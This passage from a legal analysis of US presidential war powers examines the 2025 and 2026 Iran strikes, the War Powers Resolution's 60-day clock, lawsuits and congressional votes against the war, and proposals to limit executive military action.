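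The administration relies on its claimed war with the cartels to justify those strikes, but Gaiser was unwilling to apply that theory fully to Maduro. He found the intelligence about Maduro's ties to the conflict "somewhat contradictory" and wrote that the military "probably could not target him directly for a lethal strike" outside the law of armed conflict. The secret opinion would show, among other things, how much evidence OLC requires before the military may kill the crew of a speedboat.

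## Iran, 2025 and 2026: from one night of strikes to a long war

On June 21, 2025, six months before the raid on Caracas, President Trump used force against a foreign technology program when American forces bombed three nuclear facilities in Iran. The operation ended the same night. On February 28, 2026, he began a much larger campaign against Iran that was still going on in December. Congress authorized neither operation. Executive branch lawyers could defend the first with the precedents from Libya and Syria, but the second went well beyond them.

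### One night in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and the United States joined in later that month. Seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant built into a mountain, and on another enrichment plant at Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, a center for nuclear research and processing. The operation involved more than 125 aircraft, and the strikes took less than half an hour. On June 23 Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire between Israel and Iran took effect the next day.

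In his 48-hour report, which the White House released on June 23, Trump wrote that American forces had "conducted a precision strike against three nuclear facilities". Lawfare quotes his claims that the attack was "limited in scope and purpose" and meant to limit the risk of escalation. He cited his constitutional powers "as Commander in Chief and Chief Executive" as his legal authority. His wording fits the second part of OLC's test, because Steven Engel had approved the 2018 Syria strikes as a limited attack with a low risk of escalation.

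The first part of the test, an important national interest, was easy for him to meet. Israel was an ally at war, and OLC had long accepted helping allies as an interest. A nuclear-armed Iran could plausibly threaten regional stability and Americans in the region. Engel had also accepted an interest in stopping the spread of chemical weapons, and a lawyer could extend that reasoning to nuclear weapons. On June 12 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time since 2005.

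Martin Lederman had warned about this extension in 2013. Syria had gassed civilians a week before the 2018 strikes, while Iran had no nuclear weapon and denied wanting one. The attack on Iran was therefore preventive, and Engel had not said whether an interest in stopping proliferation would be enough when nobody had used the weapons. This difference is a serious objection to using the Syria strikes as a precedent, but it would probably not have stopped OLC, which defers to the president on what the national interest requires.

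The attack was similar in scale to the one Engel had approved, with three targets, no ground troops and no attempt to take territory. But Engel had noted that no American aircraft entered Syrian airspace, whereas the B-2s flew deep into Iran. He had also reported officials' advice that escalation was unlikely. That was harder to say of Iran, which had a large missile force with tens of thousands of American troops in range and was already fighting the war that the United States was joining. A critic could reasonably say that OLC should judge the risk of that whole war rather than of the half hour of American bombing.

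The claim that the June strikes fell short of war is still fairly strong under the executive branch's own precedents, and even Goldsmith found no settled rule against the strikes.

### "Major combat operations"

Trump announced "major combat operations" against Iran on February 28, 2026, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. The administration's reasons for the war included keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, replacing its government and responding to that government's massacre of protesters that winter. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states allied with the United States. It also blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

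Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2 as "precision strikes". Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that Trump did not say which of the War Powers Resolution's reporting duties he was fulfilling. Earlier presidents had sometimes used that ambiguity to deny that the 60-day clock had started.

Congress had not authorized the war, and the administration did not claim that an older statute covered it. Anderson lists the 2001 AUMF only as an unpersuasive argument the administration might try later. The 2002 AUMF, which Trump's lawyers had cited for the killing of Qassem Soleimani, was no longer in force. That left Article II, which Trump relied on explicitly in a later report dated July 10, citing his "constitutional authority as commander in chief" and his responsibility to protect Americans and American interests, according to Roll Call's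 *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026).

It is unclear whether OLC wrote an opinion on the war. In a letter released by Senator Kelly's office (2026), 38 Democratic senators asked Trump on June 7 to publish two opinions. One was "the OLC opinion" behind his claim in May that hostilities had ended, and the other was "any OLC opinion" justifying force against Iran without Congress. The request shows that neither was public then, but not that either exists. OLC may have given its advice orally, as it did before the 2018 Syria strikes. The senators also wrote that the administration had never explained why the Constitution permits a president to launch "a war of this magnitude" alone.

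Outsiders can therefore compare the war only with what OLC wrote about earlier operations. The standard in Caroline Krass's Libya opinion depends on how long and heavy the fighting is and how much danger Americans face. By early May the Iran war had killed 13 American service members and injured hundreds, and Iran had reportedly damaged a majority of American sites in the region, according to Just Security. *'Not How It Works'* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Iran's health ministry had counted more than 3,400 people killed and 26,500 wounded by July. By November the Defense Department put the military cost at $48.3 billion.

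The war's aims are also hard to reconcile with OLC's earlier opinions. American and Israeli forces began by killing Iran's head of state, and replacing the government was among the stated reasons for a campaign of hundreds of strikes. Overthrowing a government was not the stated aim in Libya or Syria, and for Venezuela, T. Elliot Gaiser assessed a raid that would last hours.

A lawyer defending the war would probably start with how long it was expected to last, because OLC judges an operation by its anticipated length. A Democratic congressional aide quoted in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) said Trump had forecast a war of only four to six weeks. That is shorter than the 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo. The lawyer could add that the United States fought mainly from the air and sea, and that 13 deaths are few compared with the Vietnam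 casualties Gaiser used as a comparison. Iranian deaths would not count under Krass's general standard.

Even so, the case is weak. Duration is only one of OLC's factors, and an attempt to bring down the government of a large, well-armed country is not limited in its nature or scope. The forecast also depended on Iran giving in quickly. Just Security calls the war the most significant American military action without authorization from Congress since Korea. OLC under President Clinton refused to rely on Korea as a precedent.

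### A war declared over, for one purpose

The 60-day deadline, counted from the March 2 report, was May 1. Trump had ordered a two-week ceasefire on April 7 and later extended it. On April 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops in a ceasefire". A senior official said the same day that the hostilities had ended "for War Powers Resolution purposes", according to The News' *Trump admin claims war with Iran is over*.

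Trump made the claim formally in a letter to Congress on May 1, writing that there had been "no exchange of fire between United States Forces and Iran" since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". By admitting that there had been hostilities since February 28, he gave up the ambiguity in his March report. He also wrote that the Iranian threat "remains significant" and that the military was adjusting its forces in response. According to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026), this meant that the war might be far from over.

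Trump's other remarks on May 1 did not match the letter. He told reporters that every other president had considered the War Powers Resolution "totally unconstitutional" and that "we agree with that", according to CBS News. OLC's 1980 opinion upholding the time limit shows that his claim about other presidents is wrong, and he did not use the argument in his letter. At an event in Florida, he said "We're in a war" and, according to Just Security, said he had been advised to call it a "military operation" to avoid legal problems.

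American forces stayed after the ceasefire, and on April 13 they began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. On April 19 a Navy destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship, the *Toushka*, to disable it, and Marines landed from helicopters and seized it. The United States held the crew until May 3. By May 8 more than 15,000 troops, 200 aircraft and 20 warships were enforcing the blockade, according to a military statement that the senators quoted.

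More fighting followed within days of the letter. On May 4 the United States launched Project Freedom, an operation to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles that day and destroyed six Iranian speedboats. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on May 5 that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, and described the clashes as "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations". Trump suspended Project Freedom on May 6, but the next day American aircraft struck military sites in Iran after attacks on Navy warships.

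### The best case for the administration

The administration's reading of the statute is more plausible than its account of what happened that spring. Section 5(b) requires the president to end the use of force that his report covered. If that use ended on April 7, after 38 days, the president had nothing left to end on May 1. Trump would then have ended unauthorized fighting within 60 days, as Congress wanted.

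Some rule of this kind has to exist. Suppose a president fights another country for two months and makes peace, and the same country attacks American ships three years later. It would be odd to say that the president had already used up the 60 days in the earlier war. Congress did not say how long a break must last, or how complete it must be, before new fighting counts as a new event.

The executive branch's 1975 definition of hostilities also helps the administration, because it requires exchanges of fire. There is no exchange when ships obey a blockade, or when a destroyer fires on and disables a merchant ship that does not shoot back. Trump's May 1 statement may therefore have been literally accurate, although it left out what made the ceasefire look fragile.

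The administration had a different argument for the clashes in the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the original campaign and said it would be temporary. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it defensive and said there would be no shooting "unless we're shot at first". Anderson connects these statements to a position earlier administrations took when protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf and fighting the Houthis. On that view, forces that return fire in self-defense while doing something lawful have not been "introduced" into hostilities, so the clock does not start.

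Anderson's main objection is that the 60-day clock applies both during fighting and when circumstances clearly indicate that involvement in hostilities is imminent. The 1975 letter defined imminent hostilities as a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. Trump was threatening to resume the war at any moment, and the Navy was stopping ships off the coast of a country that had just fired missiles at American bases. Under the executive branch's own definition, that risk plainly existed on May 1, even if nobody had fired a shot since April 7.

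The blockade causes a further problem, because American law has long treated blockades as acts of war. In the Prize Cases the Supreme Court held that President Lincoln's proclamation of a blockade was "official and conclusive evidence" of a state of war. In its 1962 advice on Cuba, OLC wrote that a blockade is "a belligerent act", and President Kennedy chose to call his operation a quarantine. Trump did not mention the blockade of Iran in his May 1 letter.

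### The senators' reply

The 38 senators answered that hostilities had continued without a break since February 28 and that the War Powers Resolution "does not have a pause button". They stressed that section 5(b) requires the president to end "any use" of the armed forces covered by his report to Congress. Congress's phrase is broader than major combat and would cover a blockade enforced by forces from the same campaign.

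The senators also used the administration's own statements against it. Admiral Charles Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, testified on May 14 that an international armed conflict with Iran continued because of the blockade. The State Department's legal adviser had written on April 21 that deciding whether a conflict has ended requires looking at both the parties' intentions and their actions. The senators read that statement to mean that hostilities continue while either side is planning or threatening to fight if diplomacy fails. Hegseth had said repeatedly that American forces were "locked and loaded".

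These admissions are damaging but not conclusive. Cooper and the legal adviser were discussing armed conflict under international law, and the executive branch has claimed since Libya that a country can be in an armed conflict without being in hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. The senators have stronger arguments from the text and the facts.

Their point about the pause button works best against Hegseth's version of the theory. Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, made the same point to Newsday (2026), saying that nothing in the law's text or design suggests a president can pause the clock. Trump's letter made a different claim, that the war had ended, and if that were true there would be no clock to pause. Whether it had ended is a question of fact, and the facts favor the senators, because a country that is blockading its enemy's ports and seizing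 its ships is still using force even if it has suspended its bombing.

### How presidents restart the clock

If one round of hostilities has ended, the next round can start a new 60-day period. The Reagan administration developed this approach in 1987 and 1988, when the Navy repeatedly fought Iranian forces while protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf. Reagan reported the clashes to Congress one by one and sometimes added that he considered the matter closed. The conflict lasted at least ten months, but because the administration treated each clash as a separate event, none came near the 60-day limit. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who writes for Just Security, calls this "salami slicing".

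The United States had told Congress that the clashes were separate events, but it later argued nearly the opposite at the International Court of Justice. When it defended its attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it asked the judges to measure its response against a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran, not only the most recent attack.

President Obama filed separate reports at the start of the war on ISIS. Just Security accepts that the first ones tried in good faith to describe distinct missions. But by September 2014 he was reporting almost weekly, which suggested a continuous campaign. Once his lawyers relied on the 2001 AUMF, they no longer needed to treat the missions as separate. President Biden filed another series of reports between October 2023 and January 2024 on strikes against militias aligned with Iran.

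Anderson identifies two features of these cases that were missing in the spring of 2026: earlier presidents could plausibly call their clashes independent, because they did not clearly expect more fighting, and they reported each one. By May 8 Trump had not publicly filed a new report for the blockade, the seizure of the *Toushka* or Project Freedom. A 2023 amendment makes the omission harder to explain. It requires a report after any unauthorized incident involving American forces in an attack or hostilities, even defensively, unless another report already covers it. Trump therefore probably owed Congress new reports unless his March report already covered these events, in which case they belonged to the war whose deadline was May 1.

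The table below gives the deadline each event would have if it started its own clock. Each clock runs from the date a report was submitted or due, whichever came first.

| Event in 2026 | Report submitted or due | 60 days end |
|---|---|---|
| February 28: the war begins | March 2 | May 1 |
| April 13: the blockade begins | April 15 | June 14 |
| April 19: the Navy seizes the *Toushka* | April 21 | June 20 |
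| May 4: Project Freedom begins | May 6 | July 5 |
| May 7: strikes on military sites in Iran | May 9 | July 8 |
| Late June: strikes on coastal targets | Late June | Late August |
| July 7: sustained strikes resume | July 9 | September 7 |
| July 13: the blockade resumes | July 15 | September 13 |

If the war is one event, only the first row of the table matters. The deadline was May 1, or May 31 if Trump had certified that he needed 30 more days to withdraw forces safely, which he apparently did not do. If the events are separate, each new clash extends the time available, and the last deadline in the table is more than four months after the first. Under Hegseth's idea of a pause, the 60-day clock stopped at the April 7 ceasefire, 36 days after March 2. If the remaining 24 days began when the strikes resumed on July 7, they ended on July 31.

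### From July to December

Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on June 17 that was supposed to end the war, and both sides agreed to lift their blockades. Later that month, American forces struck Iranian coastal targets after an attack on a commercial vessel, and the two sides then agreed again to halt attacks (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*). On July 7, after Iran hit more merchant ships, Trump ordered a larger wave of strikes.

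Trump reported these strikes in a letter dated July 10, a day after the 48-hour deadline. Zengerle writes that the administration saw the letter as opening a new 60-day window. Trump called the strikes "defensive" and "limited, measured", and listed missile launch sites, air defenses and command centers among the targets. But he also wrote that American forces were ready to act further until Iran's government "ceases being a threat", an aim with no obvious end. By July 13 the strikes were in their third consecutive night, and Trump had announced that the blockade would resume.

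Justin Amash, a former Republican congressman, replied that "we're talking about a single war" and that a president cannot pause it and "then pretend it's a different war". The June memorandum makes the administration's position somewhat stronger than he allowed, because a signed agreement and a lifted blockade are better evidence that a war has ended than a ceasefire with a blockade still in force. But the calm lasted less than two weeks before the United States struck again. If hostilities ended only on June 17, they had already run 47 days past the May 1 deadline. The memorandum might justify a new clock in July, but it cannot excuse those 47 days.

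Even a clock that started in July ran out on September 7, and on September 24 the war was still dragging on, according to PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026). After his party's heavy losses in the November midterm elections, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might prevent another major round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). On November 24, Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) still described the administration as pursuing the war.

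By early December talks had stalled, and the two sides were exchanging strikes at a lower intensity than in the spring. The US military was enforcing the American blockade and said it had disabled a tanker that tried to get through. On December 4 an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz. The military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake, after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles toward merchant ships and American forces. The pilot survived. ABC News also reported six incidents involving tankers in the region between December 4 and 6. A British maritime agency classified five of them as attacks.

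These facts are hard to reconcile with either of Trump's theories. American forces were under fire and using force themselves, so hostilities had not terminated even under the 1975 definition. Trump could no longer rely on the July report, because its 60 days had ended three months earlier. For a 60-day period to be running on December 6, he would have needed to report a separate round of hostilities on or after October 7.

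The administration could also say that its forces are only defending themselves and merchant ships, although a blockade is hard to describe as self-defense. It could borrow Harold Koh's argument from Libya and call the remaining operations too limited to be hostilities. But Koh relied on US forces playing a supporting role under NATO against an enemy that could not hit back, while Iran has killed American troops. Or Trump could claim openly that Congress cannot limit his power to fight. Anderson describes a narrower version, in which a threat as grave as a nuclear-armed Iran gives the president an exclusive power of self-defense that no statute can restrict. Under George W. Bush, OLC implied something similar about Iraq in an opinion it has never withdrawn.

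### Forecasting escalation before the first strike

The evidence does not establish that the 2026 war was an escalation lawyers should have foreseen in June 2025. Iran fired back once after the 2025 strikes and then accepted a ceasefire, so anyone who predicted that response was right. In the eight months between the two attacks, the UN reimposed sanctions on Iran, its currency collapsed, its government killed thousands of protesters, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed Trump to attack again. War might have come without the 2025 strikes.

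But that prediction covered only a few days. OLC has never said how far ahead its lawyers should look when they judge the risk of escalation. When Engel considered whether striking Syria could lead to a wider conflict, he looked mainly at whether Syria, Russia or Iran would retaliate. When the target is a technology program, the president may also have to decide much later whether to use force again, if the program survives or recovers. Trump said that the one night of strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. In February 2026 he told Congress that Iran had restarted it. Whether or not he was right, the program was now a reason for a war, as it had been for the 2025 strikes.

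Lawyers could take this into account without predicting what a foreign government will do. They could ask officials how long a strike is likely to set the program back, and whether the president intends to strike again if it resumes. If he does, the anticipated scope and duration of the operation include the later strikes, and a half-hour attack may be the start of a campaign that lasts for years. In the case of Venezuela, Gaiser treated the lack of a contingency plan as a reason not to count a risk. That approach would discourage anyone from asking these questions.

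The forecast for 2026 failed for a different reason. Iran could not match American air power, but it could disrupt the world's oil supply by threatening merchant ships in a narrow strait with drones, missiles and small boats. That threat led to much of the later fighting. The United States blockaded Iranian ports, tried to guide ships through the strait and bombed Iran again after attacks on shipping. At the time, officials could describe most of these steps as defensive or limited. Engel's list of precautions in Syria would not have covered the threat to shipping, because it was about keeping other armed forces from shooting back.

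## What Congress and the courts have done in response

Both chambers of Congress voted in June 2026 to end the war with Iran, but the fighting was still going on in early December, nine months after the war began. Executive branch lawyers usually make the final legal judgment before a president uses force, because almost nobody outside the branch sees the plan in time to object. Congress often learns of an operation only as it begins, or from the 48-hour report. Judges can act only after someone sues, and by then the operation may be over. The lawyers' view therefore prevails unless Congress or a court reverses it afterwards, which has proved very difficult.

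### How the lawsuits have ended

Courts used to be more willing to decide these disputes. Ruhl finds that most of the cases date from before 1866, when judges addressed the question, or from after 1945, when they became reluctant to. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court ruled against a navy captain who had seized a ship on presidential orders that went beyond what Congress had authorized. The Prize Cases also began with captured ships. The owners had lost property, so they clearly had a right to be heard. Modern challengers have mostly been members of Congress, whose injury is harder to define.

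In *Campbell v. Clinton*, Representative Tom Campbell and other House members asked the courts to declare the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal. To sue, they needed standing, meaning a concrete personal injury that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court had held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual legislators usually lack standing when they complain only that Congress as a whole has lost power. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed Campbell's suit on that ground in 2000. During the war, the House had split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air campaign and had refused, 290 to 139, to order a withdrawal. Judge Laurence Silberman reasoned that the members did not need a court because Congress could have passed a law forbidding the campaign or cut off its funding.

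The three judges disagreed about whether a court could decide such a case. Silberman wrote separately that judges have no workable standard for what counts as a war, which would make the dispute a political question that courts leave to the elected branches. Judge David Tatel answered that courts had been deciding whether a war existed since the country's early years and could do so for Yugoslavia. Judge A. Raymond Randolph thought the case was also moot, because the bombing had stopped months earlier and the court had nothing left to forbid. Most modern operations end before a lawsuit does, so mootness would defeat many challenges even if the plaintiffs had standing.

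Ten House members, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued over the bombing of Libya in June 2011, after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit had passed. Judge Reggie Walton dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Obama*, that October solely for lack of standing, without deciding whether the bombing amounted to hostilities. He found it frustrating that legislators kept asking courts to reopen the question of their standing, which earlier cases had settled.

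Captain Nathan Smith, an Army officer serving in Kuwait, sued over the war against ISIS, saying that his orders conflicted with his oath to uphold the Constitution. In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that he had no standing because he could obey his orders without suffering a legal injury. She also held that whether the 2001 AUMF covered ISIS was a political question, since answering it would require military judgments about the enemy. In 2018, an appeals court held that the case was moot because Smith had left active duty.

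Together these rulings leave very few people able to sue. Legislators lose because they can pass a law instead, and a soldier loses unless he can show a personal injury and get a final ruling before he leaves the service. But a president who wants to continue a war will veto such a law, which weakens Silberman's point about legislating.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the 2025 and 2026 operations were constitutional. The boat strike litigation concerns access to a document. Maduro can challenge the legality of his capture at his trial in New York, but the Supreme Court has long allowed courts to try defendants whom the government seized unlawfully abroad. Manuel Noriega lost a similar argument after the invasion of Panama.

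The Iran war has produced the most direct challenge. On September 24, 2026, NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, 2026). In December, the related National Iranian American Council and eight Iranians whose relatives had died in the war were asking a court for the same declaration (Common Dreams, *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*, 2026). The relatives have suffered a far more concrete injury than any legislator, but they still have to persuade a judge that the war's constitutionality is not a political question.

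Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), a summary of a discussion among former government lawyers, gives some reasons why a judge might agree. Tess Bridgeman, who advised the National Security Council under Obama, noted that Trump had formally admitted that hostilities began on February 28, so a court would not have to define "hostilities." The administration also doesn't claim that a statute authorizes the war, so a judge would not face the question that troubled Kollar-Kotelly. The participants considered a service member the strongest plaintiff. A modern version of the Prize Cases could also arise if the government captured a ship in the blockade and asked a court for title to it, but by late May it had avoided doing so.

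### What *Chadha* took away

Congress meant section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution to let it stop a war without relying on judges. A simple majority in each house would pass a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in immigration law. The House, acting alone, had overturned the Justice Department's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the president. No court has ruled on section 5(c) itself, but according to Anderson's *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), the conventional view is that it is probably unconstitutional.

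*H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, a memo from the advocacy group Demand Progress, argues that *Chadha* does not apply to section 5(c) resolutions. In *Chadha*, Congress was trying to take back part of a power over deportations that it had given the Justice Department by statute. Congress never gave the president a power to start wars, so in the group's view a section 5(c) resolution only enforces a limit that the Constitution already sets.

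This is a reasonable way to distinguish the cases, but if the president never had the power to fight, he was already obliged to stop, and the resolution adds no new duty. If he did have some power, the resolution takes it away, and under *Chadha* that requires a law. The argument works best when it is already clear that the president lacks authority, and he will dispute that.

Congress must now pass a joint resolution to be sure of binding the president, and he can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. With every member present, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to uphold the veto and let a war continue. A president who acts first therefore needs much less support than the majority of both houses that the framers expected him to need to begin a war.

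*Chadha* also left Congress with different fast-track procedures for concurrent and joint resolutions. As Anderson explains, the original procedure, for concurrent resolutions, still applies in both houses. The one Congress created for joint resolutions in 1983 avoids the filibuster but applies only in the Senate. The House majority's leaders can therefore block a binding joint resolution, but opponents of a war can still force a House vote on a concurrent resolution, which is probably not binding.

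### The votes from 2019 to 2026

Congress has twice sent a president a joint resolution to end or prevent fighting, and Trump vetoed both. The first would have ended American involvement in the Yemen war. The second, passed after the killing of Qassem Soleimani, would have barred hostilities against Iran without congressional authorization. Both times, the Senate fell 13 votes short of overriding the veto.

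The table gives votes in favor first.

| Date | Subject | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2019 | Yemen | Senate 54–46, House 247–175 | Veto; override failed 53–45 |
| February and March 2020 | Iran | Senate 55–45, House 227–186 | Veto; override failed 49–44 |
| June 27, 2025 | Iran | Senate 47–53 | Failed |
| November 6, 2025 | Venezuela | Senate 49–51 | Failed |
| December 17, 2025 | Venezuela | House 211–213 | Failed |
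| January 22, 2026 | Venezuela | House 215–215 | Failed on a tie |
| April 2026 | Iran | House 213–214 | Failed |
| May 14, 2026 | Iran | House 212–212 | Failed on a tie |
| May 19, 2026 | Iran | Senate 50–47 | Moved a joint resolution out of committee |
| June 3, 2026 | Iran | House 215–208 | Passed H.Con.Res. 86 |
| June 23, 2026 | Iran | Senate 50–48 | Passed H.Con.Res. 86 |
| July 23, 2026 | Iran | House 214–208 | Passed H.Con.Res. 89 |
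| September 15, 2026 | Iran | House 220–204 | Passed H.Con.Res. 93 |
| September 24, 2026 | Iran | Senate 49–50 | Rejected H.Con.Res. 89 |
| November 19, 2026 | Iran | Senate 48–51 | Rejected H.Con.Res. 93 |

The Senate came closest to acting on Venezuela just after the raid. On January 8, 2026, it voted 52 to 47 to take up a joint resolution, with five Republicans in favor. Six days later, two of them changed sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to remove the resolution's fast-track status. Republicans argued that the fast-track procedure covers only forces engaged in hostilities and that American troops were no longer fighting in Venezuela. The meaning of "hostilities" can therefore decide whether senators get a vote, as well as whether the 60-day clock runs, and after a short raid they usually will not get one.

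Opposition to the Iran war grew slowly in Congress. House Democrats lost by one vote in April, according to PBS, and on a tie in May, according to News From The States, before winning in June. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) called H.Con.Res. 86 the first measure of its kind to pass both chambers. Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) explains that several Republican senators were away on June 23 and that the fast track for concurrent resolutions let Democrats go straight to a final vote. The next day, the Senate rejected another Iran measure after key Republicans shifted their votes, CBS News reported.

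The White House responded on the day of the Senate vote with the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). It cites *Chadha* to argue that the resolution has no legal force, and adds that "there are no present hostilities" from which to remove US forces. Its next paragraph says that the president may need to act before Iran attacks because of "the ongoing international armed conflict with Iran". The administration was again relying on the distinction between armed conflict and hostilities that Koh drew over Libya. Two weeks after the vote, Trump ordered a larger wave of strikes.

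On July 23 the House passed a second concurrent resolution with four Republican votes, and the Senate rejected a separate measure soon afterwards. Susan Collins was the only Republican senator to vote for that measure, while John Fetterman, a Democrat, voted against it and four Republicans were absent, Common Dreams (2026) reported. In September three more House Republicans joined the opposition, according to Yilek's *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* (2026). The Senate rejected a resolution on November 19, two weeks after heavy Republican midterm losses that The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* linked largely to voters' frustration with the war. Before the vote, Senator Tim Kaine reminded colleagues that Congress had already told Trump to withdraw and he had not complied, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects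 measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

### What a resolution can do without the force of law

Before the June vote, Senator James Risch predicted in the Congressional Record that the resolution would have "no effect" and that the president would not pay attention to it. His forecast was right, but Anderson argues that the resolution still matters legally because of how OLC defends presidential power.

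OLC's argument from past practice depends on Congress having accepted what presidents did. A resolution that passes both houses is strong evidence that Congress did not accept it. The Supreme Court has considered committee reports, floor debates and simple resolutions when weighing past practice in other disputes between the branches, and the executive branch cites nonbinding measures when they favor the president. Anderson adds that an adopted concurrent resolution may carry more weight with a judge than a vetoed joint resolution, although the joint resolution would have had more force if it had become law.

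A resolution might also make courts more willing to hear a lawsuit by members of Congress. In 1990 members sued to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without a vote in Congress. Judge Harold Greene refused to treat the issue as a political question but dismissed the case as premature, because a majority of Congress had not taken a position. Some later courts have similarly looked for a "constitutional impasse" between the branches. H.Con.Res. 86 comes much closer to such an impasse than anything the plaintiffs in *Campbell* or *Kucinich* could show.

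The Supreme Court has suggested that a chamber of Congress may sue over an injury to the institution where an individual member may not. Representative Gregory Meeks, the sponsor of H.Con.Res. 86, introduced a second resolution that would require the Speaker to go to court to enforce it. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats said this would ease doubts about standing. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed ending the war, but a new House meets in January 2027 and could take a different view.

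Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* warns that presidents cite failed votes as proof that Congress acquiesced. A government lawyer defending the Iran war in December could point to the Senate's rejections in September and November. Opponents reply that those votes did not repeal the June resolution or authorize anything, and that a senator may vote no for reasons unrelated to the Constitution. Still, their case was weaker by the end of the year than it had been on June 23.

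### Money

Congress has had more success when it has used its control of spending. American forces stopped fighting in Vietnam under a peace agreement in January 1973, but Nixon continued to bomb Cambodia. In June Congress attached an immediate cutoff of funds for the bombing to a spending bill. Nixon vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override the veto. But much of the government needed new money by July 1, and opponents of the bombing were ready to add the same cutoff to other bills. Nixon accepted a deadline of August 15 for ending combat anywhere in Indochina, and the bombing ended that day. A federal judge had ordered the bombing to stop in July, but higher courts blocked the order.

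After eighteen American soldiers died in a single battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, in October 1993, Clinton promised to bring the troops home by March 31, 1994. The Senate voted 76 to 23 to bar spending on the operation after that date, with small exceptions such as protecting diplomats, and Congress put the limit into the annual defense spending law. This cutoff is weaker evidence of Congress's power than the one for Cambodia because Clinton had already chosen the date, although the law did make it hard for him to change his mind.

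Nixon could veto a funding cutoff as easily as a withdrawal order, but he needed the rest of the bill that contained the cutoff. If a president asks for extra money for a war, either house can refuse, and he has nothing to veto. Opponents will accuse members who withhold money of abandoning troops in the field. The method is also slow, so it can end a campaign that lasts for months but can't stop one night of strikes, which a president can carry out with money and missiles that Congress provided long before.

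A failed resolution can still lead to later limits on spending and policy, as happened with Yemen. Anderson notes that the bipartisan majority behind the vetoed Yemen measure wrote restrictions on some of the American activities into later defense bills. Trump had to accept the restrictions to get the bills' funding and authority.

### Changing the statute

The most common proposal is to define "hostilities". According to Lawfare, critics accused several administrations of ignoring the 60-day limit, including those of Reagan, Clinton, Obama and Biden, and each of these four responded with a narrow reading of the text. A bill that Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021 would have counted lethal force as hostilities even when it was remote or intermittent, which would cover the drones over Libya and the boat strikes. It would also have shortened the limit to 20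 days and automatically cut off funds after that.

Representative John Larson's No Funds for Illegal Wars Act would apply the last idea by ending spending on the Iran war and barring any president from waging war without explicit approval, according to his office. With an automatic cutoff, the president would need a majority in Congress to continue a war, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds to stop him. The cutoff would still depend on someone deciding that hostilities had begun, and the executive branch would have every reason to say they had not, so Congress would need to pass both the cutoff and a definition of hostilities. Bridgeman suggested adding such changes to the annual defense bill, along with a right to sue, and wording them so that they do not single out Iran or take effect immediately. That might attract Republicans who would not vote against a war their own president is fighting.

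*A Different Way for Congress*, from the newsletter Bauer writes with Goldsmith, proposes that Congress confront the lawyers directly through a joint resolution. The draft would declare that OLC opinions inconsistent with Congress's view are "not a constitutional basis" for using force, and it names two 2002 opinions on Iraq. Without a vote in Congress, a president could still repel attacks, rescue Americans, respond to imminent or specific acts of terrorism, and protect free passage at sea and in the air. A president could also respond to a severe and direct military threat to a vital interest, but only in an emergency that leaves Congress no time to act. That last condition would give presidents a reason to ask Congress when there is time, which Krass's test does not.

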